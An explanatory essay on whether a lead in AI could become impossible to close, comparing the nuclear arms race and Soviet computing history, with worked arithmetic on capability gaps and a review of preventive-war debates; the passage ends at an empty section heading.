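# Can a technological lead become impossible to close? Computing races and the nuclear arms race compared

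## What does it mean to say that a lead cannot be closed?

A country that leads in a technology usually loses its lead eventually, because rivals copy, buy or reinvent what it has. But some governments, AI companies and researchers claim that a country ahead in computing, especially in AI, could pass a point after which no rival can catch up. They often support this claim by comparing the computing race with the nuclear arms race, in which the first lead lasted four years.

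Some versions of this claim are stronger than others. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, wrote in FedScoop's *The next 24 months in AI could shape the next 100 years* that whoever controls a superintelligent model, one far beyond human ability, will gain a "decisive and possibly irreversible advantage". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was more careful in early 2025. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the strongest models for a while, and "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He added that it was unclear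 whether such a world would last. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) repeats the argument for a durable lead but warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* disagrees, describing AI as a continuous technology in which no single threshold gives anyone a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one.

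Part of this disagreement is about words. "Winning", "durable" and "irreversible" describe different outcomes, and a person can believe in one without the others. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei to specify which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

### The basic terms

The leader is the country or bloc that is ahead, and the follower is the one trying to catch up. Compute is the computing power, in chips and data centres, that developers need to train and run AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time, so it can lose the label when better models appear. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or related technology abroad. According to Anthropic, the American controls on China cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company can train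 its models on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia.

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from leader to follower by publication, trade, hiring, copying or theft. AI has added two channels. A developer may release an open-weight model, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. A follower may also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and three American security agencies made a similar accusation on 8 September 2026, as reported in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

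Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Writers use the term in two senses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, means any growing contribution of AI to AI research, and says that this is starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, about which the company wrote, "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible, but the difference in meaning matters for predictions of a permanent lead, since a modest speed-up of human researchers would affect a rival very differently from fully automated AI development.

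### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A lead can be measured in three ways, and "six months behind" gives only one of them. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. When both sides move at the same steady speed, the lag and the catch-up time are equal, which is probably why people confuse them.

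Suppose capability is measured by something that can double, such as the length of the task a system can finish on its own. If both sides double every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power L/D. With a lag of 6 months and a doubling time of 7 months, that is 2 to the power 6/7, or about 1.8. If the doubling time falls to 4 months and the lag stays at 6, the leader's advantage grows to 2 to the power 6/4, or about 2.8.

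The lag and the gap can move in opposite directions. If the follower cuts its lag from 6 months to 5 while the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, the gap still rises from 1.8 to about 2.4. To keep the gap at 1.8, the follower would have to cut its lag to below three and a half months. So a report that a country is "now only five months behind" can be true even if its systems fell further short of the leader's that year.

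Catch-up time depends on how fast the follower will move from now on, which neither of the other figures includes. A leader that is 2.8 times ahead is one and a half doublings ahead. A follower that doubles every 7 months needs ten and a half months to cover that distance. A follower that doubles every 3 months, because it can copy much of the work, needs four and a half months.

| Situation | Calendar lag | Capability gap | Catch-up time |
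|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every 7 months | 6 months | 1.8 times | 6 months |
| Both double every 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 times | 6 months |
| Leader doubles every 4 months, follower every 7 | 6 months | 2.8 times | 10.5 months |
| Leader doubles every 4 months, follower every 3 | 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.5 months |
| Both doubled every 4 months, then the leader stood still for 2 months | 6 months | 2.0 times | 4 months |

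Each row describes a single moment, and the calendar lag is the same in all of them, but what happens next differs a good deal. In the third row the leader is pulling away. A year later the lag is about 11 months, the gap is nearly sevenfold and the catch-up time is more than 19 months. In the fourth row the follower is gaining, though more slowly than its catch-up time suggests. It reaches the leader's present level in four and a half months, but by then the leader has moved on. The follower starts one and a half doublings behind and gains one twelfth of a doubling each month, so it takes 18 months to draw level.

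In the second row, the follower exactly matches the leader's speed, so it never catches up, but six months after the leader reaches any level, the follower reaches it too. Whether that counts as a lead that cannot be closed depends on what the lead is for. If the worry is that a rival will get a particular weapon, the lead only delays that by six months. But if the two sides' systems will fight each other directly, a permanent gap of 2.8 times might decide the outcome.

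Rankings, which much of the press coverage relies on, measure none of the three. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was third in the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's ranking. The Korea Times reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Kimi K3 was no worse than before. Six models had overtaken it, but the ranking does not show by how much.

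The arithmetic also leaves out the step from a better model to more power. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb a new AI technology. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that a state could field a new capability in targeting, or in finding software vulnerabilities, within weeks. Both could be right, since a model that finds software vulnerabilities needs little besides a computer, while a fleet of autonomous drones needs factories and trained crews. A lead of a given length therefore matters more in some fields than in others, and a single figure for "the AI lead" hides this difference.

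### Three ways for a lead to become final

The point of no return is the moment after which a follower can no longer close the gap by any effort open to it. A long lead can still be temporary. If a leader is a thousand times ahead and the follower halves that ratio every five years, the lead lasts about half a century and then ends. A companion essay to a RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors were both commanding but eroded. Much of what advocates of a lead hope for is also temporary. Anthropic would like to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a rival two years behind would still reach the same point two years later. For a lead to be final, some further condition must hold, and there are three candidates.

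**The follower's growth never matches the leader's.** The leader doesn't have to obstruct the follower. Its progress feeds on itself, through recursive self-improvement or through money and chips, so the gap keeps growing. Amodei had this kind of lead in mind in 2025, and his reason was that AI systems can help make smarter ones. The condition is hard to meet because it has to hold for every effort the follower could make, including spending a much larger share of its national income, and after counting everything the follower can copy. There also can't be a ceiling close above the leader, because if capability levels off, even for a few years, a slower follower reaches the same level.

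**The leader uses its lead to stop the follower.** Growth rates matter much less in this case, and a short lead might be enough. In the ChinaTalk interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, describes how a leader could use a brief advantage. AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it, so the side that gets there first can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, and can plant hidden exploits in its opponent's systems as a deterrent. Danzig calls this first-mover advantage "significant but perishable". That gives the leader a reason to use the advantage before it disappears, and gives a follower who sees this coming a reason for preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Export controls are a much milder way to hold back a follower. They are meant to slow it down, and by themselves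 they leave it free to build its own chips.

**The follower stops trying.** It might decide that catching up costs too much, or that the leader's terms are tolerable. Such a lead is permanent only in practice, because a later government could resume the effort. It can become impossible to close if the leader keeps growing while the follower is idle. Outsiders can easily confuse giving up with choosing to compete in another area. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China plans to accept models one or two years behind the American ones and put them to work sooner, in robots, drones and missile targeting. On that reading, China accepts the lag in models because it expects to win anyway.

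### A level of power and a direction of change

Two technical terms describe much of what is meant by a lead that cannot be closed, and writers often treat them as closely related. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the older term, decisive strategic advantage, and defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (as quoted by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis). The newer term, decisive economic advantage, comes from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) by RAND, an American research institute, which defines it as an economic regime in which asymmetries widen over time and progressively limit the follower's ability to contest the leader's position.

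Bostrom's term describes how much power a country has, while RAND's describes whether its lead is growing. A country with an enormous but shrinking lead might be able to dominate the world this year but not in ten years, so it would have Bostrom's kind of advantage without RAND's. The reverse is also possible. A country's economy might be only a tenth larger than its rival's, too little to dominate anyone yet, but its lead could feed its own growth and widen every year. The companion essay likewise says that a decisive economic advantage is "not the same as being ahead", and that the test is whether the lead is converging or diverging.

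Bostrom's bar is very high. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on the situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating others may be much harder than destroying them. Mateusz adds that far stronger powers have often failed to gain control. The United States outmatched its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and did not get the governments it wanted. These cases are good evidence that domination is not easy, but weaker evidence on whether a leader could halt a rival's AI programme, which is a smaller task than running the rival's country. Mateusz also treats Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" as equivalent to Bostrom's term, which seems hasty, because a state can be militarily superior to every rival and still be unable to dominate them all.

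Neither term means quite the same thing as the point of no return. A state with the power to dominate might decline to use it, and its rivals could then catch up. A gap can also be widening while a follower still has time to act. RAND finds that a follower who acts while the economic gap is small gets much better returns than one who waits, which implies that early action can still help. Counting cases in the report's simulations required a threshold for the size of the gap as well as continued divergence. The threshold was a hundredfold gap in income with the system still diverging, and between 40% and 60% of the runs crossed it.

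That line is about income, and the model explicitly leaves out military and geopolitical power. The difference is large where nuclear weapons are concerned. A country a hundred times richer than its rival may still be unable to coerce it if the rival has second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

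## How did the Soviet Union close the American nuclear lead?

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its own in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. Some American leaders expected from the start that it would end. In April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Truman that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that it was "practically certain" that the United States could not keep it indefinitely (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). Officials disagreed about how long the lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, told the Senate in November 1945 to expect 15 or 20 years.

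### A project that waited for Hiroshima

Soviet physicists had their own early research to build on. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of explosive material. They started from an article by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain who had wondered whether to publish it. Peierls also used the article in the secret memorandum that set off British work on a bomb.

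The German invasion of June 1941 stopped this research. That October, a Soviet spy in London passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years, but Soviet leaders did not act on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people.

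Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Donald Steury (2005) calls the Soviet Union's certainty that a bomb would work an "incalculable advantage." The timing suggests that this certainty mattered most to the politicians. Soviet physicists already thought a bomb was possible, and Stalin had read reports about the American one, but neither had persuaded him to fund an industry to build one. A group of Manhattan Project scientists had foreseen something like this in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued in June 1945 that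 if the United States did not reveal its weapon, other nations would enter the race reluctantly and on guesswork.

The American government also published useful information itself. Days after Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth left out how to build the bomb but described the methods that had worked for producing its two possible explosives, enriched uranium and plutonium. According to Steury, the CIA failed to account for the value of this report and other sources to Moscow. The report can't have settled which method was best, because the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued all of them at once.

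### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. He also reported that plutonium splits spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet scientists could not have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to test. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

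Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union fall between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone in 1950, in a newspaper report reprinted by Papers Past as *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had every reason to credit the scientists rather than the spies, puts the saving at "one or two years at most" in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). He adds that Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. William Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, also gives a year or two, citing Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. A summary of that book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives a vaguer estimate of "months or even years".

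These are estimates of something nobody can observe, and they may be too high if the design was not what delayed the project. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. The delay came largely from production. Trouble with plutonium forced the project to shut its first production reactor for a year, and it made no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If the scientists were going to wait for plutonium anyway, they could have done some of the design work in the meantime. But the intelligence covered more than the design, and it began to reach Kurchatov in 1942.

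### The attempt to corner uranium

Every route to a bomb needs uranium, and Groves tried to control all of it. According to the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves acquired 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, through the Combined Development Trust, a joint body with Britain. The best ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet miners often had to mine ore that contained only 1% or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help process the ore.

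The United States also tried to keep uranium in Germany out of Soviet hands. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area they were about to hand over to the Soviet army, and American bombers hit a plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from, although Khariton and a colleague had already found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, so it may have saved nearly as much time as all Soviet spying did, by some estimates.

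The lasting solution came in 1946, when Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border between the Soviet zone of Germany and Czechoslovakia. A State Department memorandum of July 1949 gives the agreed American and British intelligence estimate of Soviet production as 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons, or more than four-fifths, came from outside the Soviet Union. According to the memorandum, the German deposits were expected to run out in about a year, but miners were still working them in 1990.

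The American attempt to deny the Soviet Union uranium failed because Groves had cornered only the known ore. Hardly anyone had looked for more before the war, since uranium had few uses apart from making a yellow pigment. Franck and colleagues pointed out in 1945 that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, probably had large reserves. Still, Gordin thinks the shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project. Denial probably lengthened the American monopoly, but only by the time the Soviet government needed to find another source.

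It also misled the people who had imposed it. In 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. All of American industry made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was turning ore into uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make about 60 tons of metal. CIA analysts considered that possibility but rejected it because their geological figures indicated that the Soviet Union did not have that much ore. According to Steury, they trusted prewar surveys over shipping documents from the plant.

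### What the forecasters got wrong

American forecasts ranged from two years to never. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, thought in 1944 that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Franck and colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years from the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw even. Gordin has collected several later forecasts, including those of the physicists Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz.

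| Forecaster | Date | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 3 or 4 years (1947–48) | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration (1948–49) | Within about a year |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace (1952–55) | 3 to 6 years too late |
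| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years (1951) | 2 years too late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy (1960–65) | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 5 years (1951) | 2 years too late |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1 to 4 years too late |
| CIA and other agencies | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | 10 months, or nearly 4 years, too late |

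Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on this list, but he made the worst forecast. He knew how hard the industrial work had been and that he held the uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Gordin points out that Groves was right about the obstacles, since ore shortages and ruined factories slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves assumed that the Soviet government would have normal priorities, and Stalin could force an impoverished country to put a nuclear industry ahead of food. The forecasts by Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were off by two years, about as much time as the spies may have saved, so they might have been nearly right if the Soviet Union had had to work everything out alone.

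The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate between 1946 and 1949. In 1946 it gave a range of 1950 to 1953. In July 1948 the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the CIA's director sent to the president, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and described a test by mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". The analysts had based their timetable on the American project, and as late as 1950 they did not believe that Soviet spying had helped. They were also looking for the wrong type of reactor. A memorandum of July 1949 reported proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, a material that some reactors need, but not even a rumour of graphite suitable for the other main type. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor. On 20 September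 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, the CIA issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

American intelligence later overestimated Soviet missile strength. Soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the agencies warned that it might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians called the supposed American shortfall the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of Soviet territory, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the true number at about four, fewer than the United States had.

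Analysts in the 1940s based their estimates on the limits of Soviet industry, while those in the 1950s considered what it could produce if it tried. Neither group had much direct evidence, so their estimates depended on their assumptions and sometimes on their interests. The Air Force, which would carry the American bombs, had favoured early dates for the first Soviet bomb, while the Navy had favoured late ones. The Cato Institute (2013), a libertarian think tank, argues that myths about enemy capability have long supported American nuclear policy and that some of them helped manage Pentagon politics.

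### A closer race for the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and it can be hundreds of times as powerful. The United States tested its first large one in November 1952, with an explosion equal to about ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a weaker design by Andrei Sakharov, equal to 400,000 tons, in August 1953. In November 1955 it tested a two-stage bomb, which worked on the same principle as the American device and could be made much larger. The Soviet lag was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts, compared with four years for the atomic bomb.

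The Soviet Union relied less on spying for the hydrogen bomb than it had for the atomic bomb. Fuchs had passed on an early American design in 1948, and Beria gave it to one of two Soviet teams. Sakharov was on the other, which did not see it. When Kurchatov and his colleagues asked permission for the 1955 test, they wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle, but guessed that they had from the size of the American explosions. Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviet scientists found the principle themselves.

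The United States again gave the Soviet programme a reason to hurry. Soviet physicists had recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, and Beria had ignored them. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Beria asked for draft decrees almost at once, and Stalin signed them within the month.

### Why the monopoly was not used to stop the follower

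Growth alone would not have made the American lead permanent, so the United States would have had to stop the Soviet programme while it still could. It first tried diplomacy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was running. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the Americans destroy their bombs first and that controls follow. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

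The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered because the United States would still have known how to build a bomb after giving up its own, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it learned. Holloway doubts that a better offer would have worked, because he thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans said.

Pressure did not work either. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped to use the bomb as a bargaining tool, but OSTI reports that by October 1945 he had come home from negotiations disillusioned with it as a diplomatic weapon. Stalin had decided to make no concessions that might look like fear. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He also did not believe the Americans, who were sending their soldiers home, would start a war.

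His confidence had some basis, because the United States had very few bombs for most of the monopoly. The table shows declassified totals for the United States and estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen for the Soviet Union.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
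| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |

In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, asked a committee what an atomic air offensive would achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) concluded that it would do enormous damage to Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Holloway describes a later study from a Soviet weapons laboratory, which similarly found that even the thousand or so American bombs of 1953 could not have won a war. It also found that the roughly 5,000 weapons of 1957, many of them hydrogen bombs, could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

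The United States gained the ability to destroy the Soviet Union only after the Soviet Union could retaliate. In 1948 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it could not have won a war quickly. By 1957 it might have been able to destroy the Soviet Union, but it would have risked losing its own cities or those of its allies.

### The case for preventive war

Some people wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten it with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He later denied having said this, then admitted it. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, went further. After his death, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.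 In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

The argument for preventive war compares a war now with a war later. If a later war would be ten times as destructive, then counting only expected losses, an attack now is worth it only if the chance of that later war is above one in ten. Von Neumann thought war was close to certain, but by the same calculation, anyone who put the chance at one in twenty should have opposed an attack. The calculation also assumes that an early war would permanently end the Soviet nuclear program. After a bombing campaign, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt its laboratories.

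NSC-68, a secret U.S. government policy paper of April 1950 that called for a great increase in military spending after the Soviet test, rejected preventive war on practical and moral grounds. It argued that an atomic attack probably would not make the Kremlin give in, that the Soviet army would respond by overrunning most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. It did, however, call for American forces to be ready to hit the Soviet Union, if possible, before a Soviet attack already on its way could land.

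Bad forecasting may have contributed to this restraint. In 1948, Truman's advisers gave mid-1953 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb, so he had little reason to do anything drastic that year. The CIA learned that its estimate was wrong only after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, when it was too late to act before the American monopoly ended.

Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that concern about the coming loss of American nuclear superiority was widespread at high levels, especially in the Air Force, and lasted well beyond 1949. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a note to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His government formally ruled out preventive war at the end of 1954. Most earlier accounts had treated preventive war as an idea that interested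 only a few generals and intellectuals, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) still held that the West had not been inclined to exploit its temporary superiority, let alone to attack.

Trachtenberg also argued that the changing balance affected ordinary policy. American leaders were cautious in the first winter of the Korean War because they felt weak, and they became more willing to escalate once their rearmament took effect. This broader claim has better evidence behind it than the claim that they nearly attacked.

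Historians who read these documents still disagree, partly because they define preventive war differently. An unprovoked attack, an ultimatum backed by force and a first strike when war seems imminent are separate policies, and more people count as supporters if all three are included. The records are also hard to interpret because officials spoke more freely in private than on paper, and a president who raised an idea may have been testing it or wanting to hear it refuted. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) attributes scholars' limited ability to explain American nuclear choices to methodological, linguistic and normative barriers. No president ordered a preventive war, which some historians take as proof that the idea was never serious, while others think the decision was close and could have gone differently.

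### Why numbers stopped mattering so much

The United States kept its lead after the Soviet test ended its monopoly, with about 12 times as many weapons as the Soviet Union in both 1955 and 1960. The Soviet Union reached 200 weapons in 1955, five or six years after the United States, and about 1,600 in 1960, six or seven years after. Measured this way, it was more years behind in 1960 than at the time of its first test. The two countries drew level only in the 1970s.

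The Soviet Union, though still behind, was much safer in 1960 than in 1949. *The Eroding Balance of Terror* (CNAS, 2018) quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and from now on must be to avert them. Nuclear weapons could serve that purpose only if they could survive a surprise attack. Bombers parked on a few airfields could not, and for much of the 1950s Soviet leaders had reason to fear that an American first strike would leave them with almost no weapons to retaliate with. Both sides then put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines that an attacker would first have had to find. By the mid-1960s, each had a second-strike capability.

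A numerical lead is worth little after that. Suppose the follower has 300 warheads and the leader's attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average 15 survive, enough to destroy 15 cities. To have even a one-in-two chance of destroying all 300, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.8% against each, if the outcomes are independent. More warheads would help the leader only a little, because aiming a second one at a silo improves the odds of destroying it, but extra warheads are no use against submarines the leader can't find.

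During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but Kennedy still warned that in a nuclear war "even the fruits of victory would be ashes in our mouth." Political leaders still cared about the size of their arsenals. Holloway says that the Soviet Union decided after the crisis to match the American arsenal because it thought the Americans would not otherwise treat it as an equal. By the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 weapons. Having a larger arsenal brought prestige, and perhaps some confidence in a crisis, but it did not let either country disarm the other.

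But a country can lose its second-strike capability. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to escaping mutual deterrence. Russian forces had shrunk and decayed since the Cold War. Russia's submarines spent most of their time in port, its mobile missiles rarely left their bases, and its warning system had gaps, while American missiles had become much more accurate. Lieber and Press modelled a surprise American attack and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and long-range missile. If they were right, the American lead had regained the value it lost in the 1960s, partly because Russia had stopped keeping up.

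Critics replied later that year in *Foreign Affairs*, which had published the article. Peter Flory, a senior Pentagon official, denied that the United States was seeking such a capability. Others objected to the assumptions, above all that the attack would be a complete surprise. Russia could put its submarines to sea and disperse its missiles at the first sign of a crisis, which is when an American president might consider attacking. Lieber and Press had shown that a disarming strike might succeed, but a president would need to be certain of success before ordering one. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues from the historical record that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. That is strong evidence of how presidents behave when a few surviving warheads could destroy their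 cities, but weaker evidence of what one would do if new ways of tracking submarines and mobile missiles made success look certain.

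## Have earlier leads in computing lasted?

The Soviet Union caught up in nuclear weapons within about four years, but it never caught up in computers. It built its first computer only two years after the first Western one, but by the 1970s its industry was seven to ten years behind, and in the late 1980s the gap was at least as large. Other leads in computing did not last. American companies lost the market for memory chips to Japanese companies, a Dutch company overtook the Japanese makers of chip-printing machines, and the title of fastest supercomputer has passed between three countries.

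### From two years behind to ten

Soviet engineers began work in 1948 on the MESM, a computer that kept its instructions in memory, as modern ones do. It ran in 1951. Britain had built the first such machine in 1949, and the United States had two in 1950, so *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) counts the MESM as close to the state of the art. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into series production.

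American companies then discovered that businesses would buy computers to handle payrolls, stock and accounts. Soviet planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation and made few of them. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the Soviet Union built about 800 computers in 1970, while the United States built about 16,000.

The BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the period, went into production in 1965. Until 1973 it was at least ten times as powerful as any other computer the Soviet Union made in series. Its processor was still much slower than that of the American CDC 6600, which was a year or two older. The CIA reported that the BESM-6 could not run at full speed because it had too little memory, no magnetic disks and unreliable input and output equipment. Soviet factories had made only 32 by the end of 1970.

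In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. A Soviet attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and poorly suited to business data, so the Soviet government decided to work with its East European allies to copy IBM's design. It announced the project, known as Ryad, in 1967, and the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) dates the final decision to follow IBM to 1969. The partners produced only about 1,700 Ryads between 1971 and 1975, 10 to 15% of what planners had expected, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

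American estimates of the Soviet lag varied with what the analysts compared. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when each country first delivered equivalent products, and estimated that Soviet mainframes, the large general-purpose machines, were seven to eight years behind. Counting quality, quantity and value for money would have added about four years.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
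|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1971 | A Soviet computer that might be ready in 1975, and its American model of 1964 | 11 years |
| CIA, 1977 | Computer technology in Soviet military and industrial use | Roughly 10 years |
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computers in the mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computers in the late 1980s (forecast) | About 15 years |
| CIA, 1985 | First deliveries, by type of equipment | 3 years (internal memory) to more than 10 (magnetic disks) |

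The first Ryad series and its successor both arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated. So the Soviet lag in mainframes grew in the 1950s and 1960s and then held roughly steady, at least by delivery dates. If performance doubled every two years, an eight-year lag would have left Soviet machines one sixteenth as powerful as IBM's.

Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which took office in 1985, hoped to match Western technology by 2000. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* estimated that Soviet information technology was then five to ten years or more behind. In *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, Janouch retells a joke he heard in Moscow about Japanese experts who come to measure how far behind Soviet electronics is. The experts tell their hosts that they had thought the lag was 15 or 20 years but have now concluded that it is forever.

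### Why the Soviet Union did not catch up

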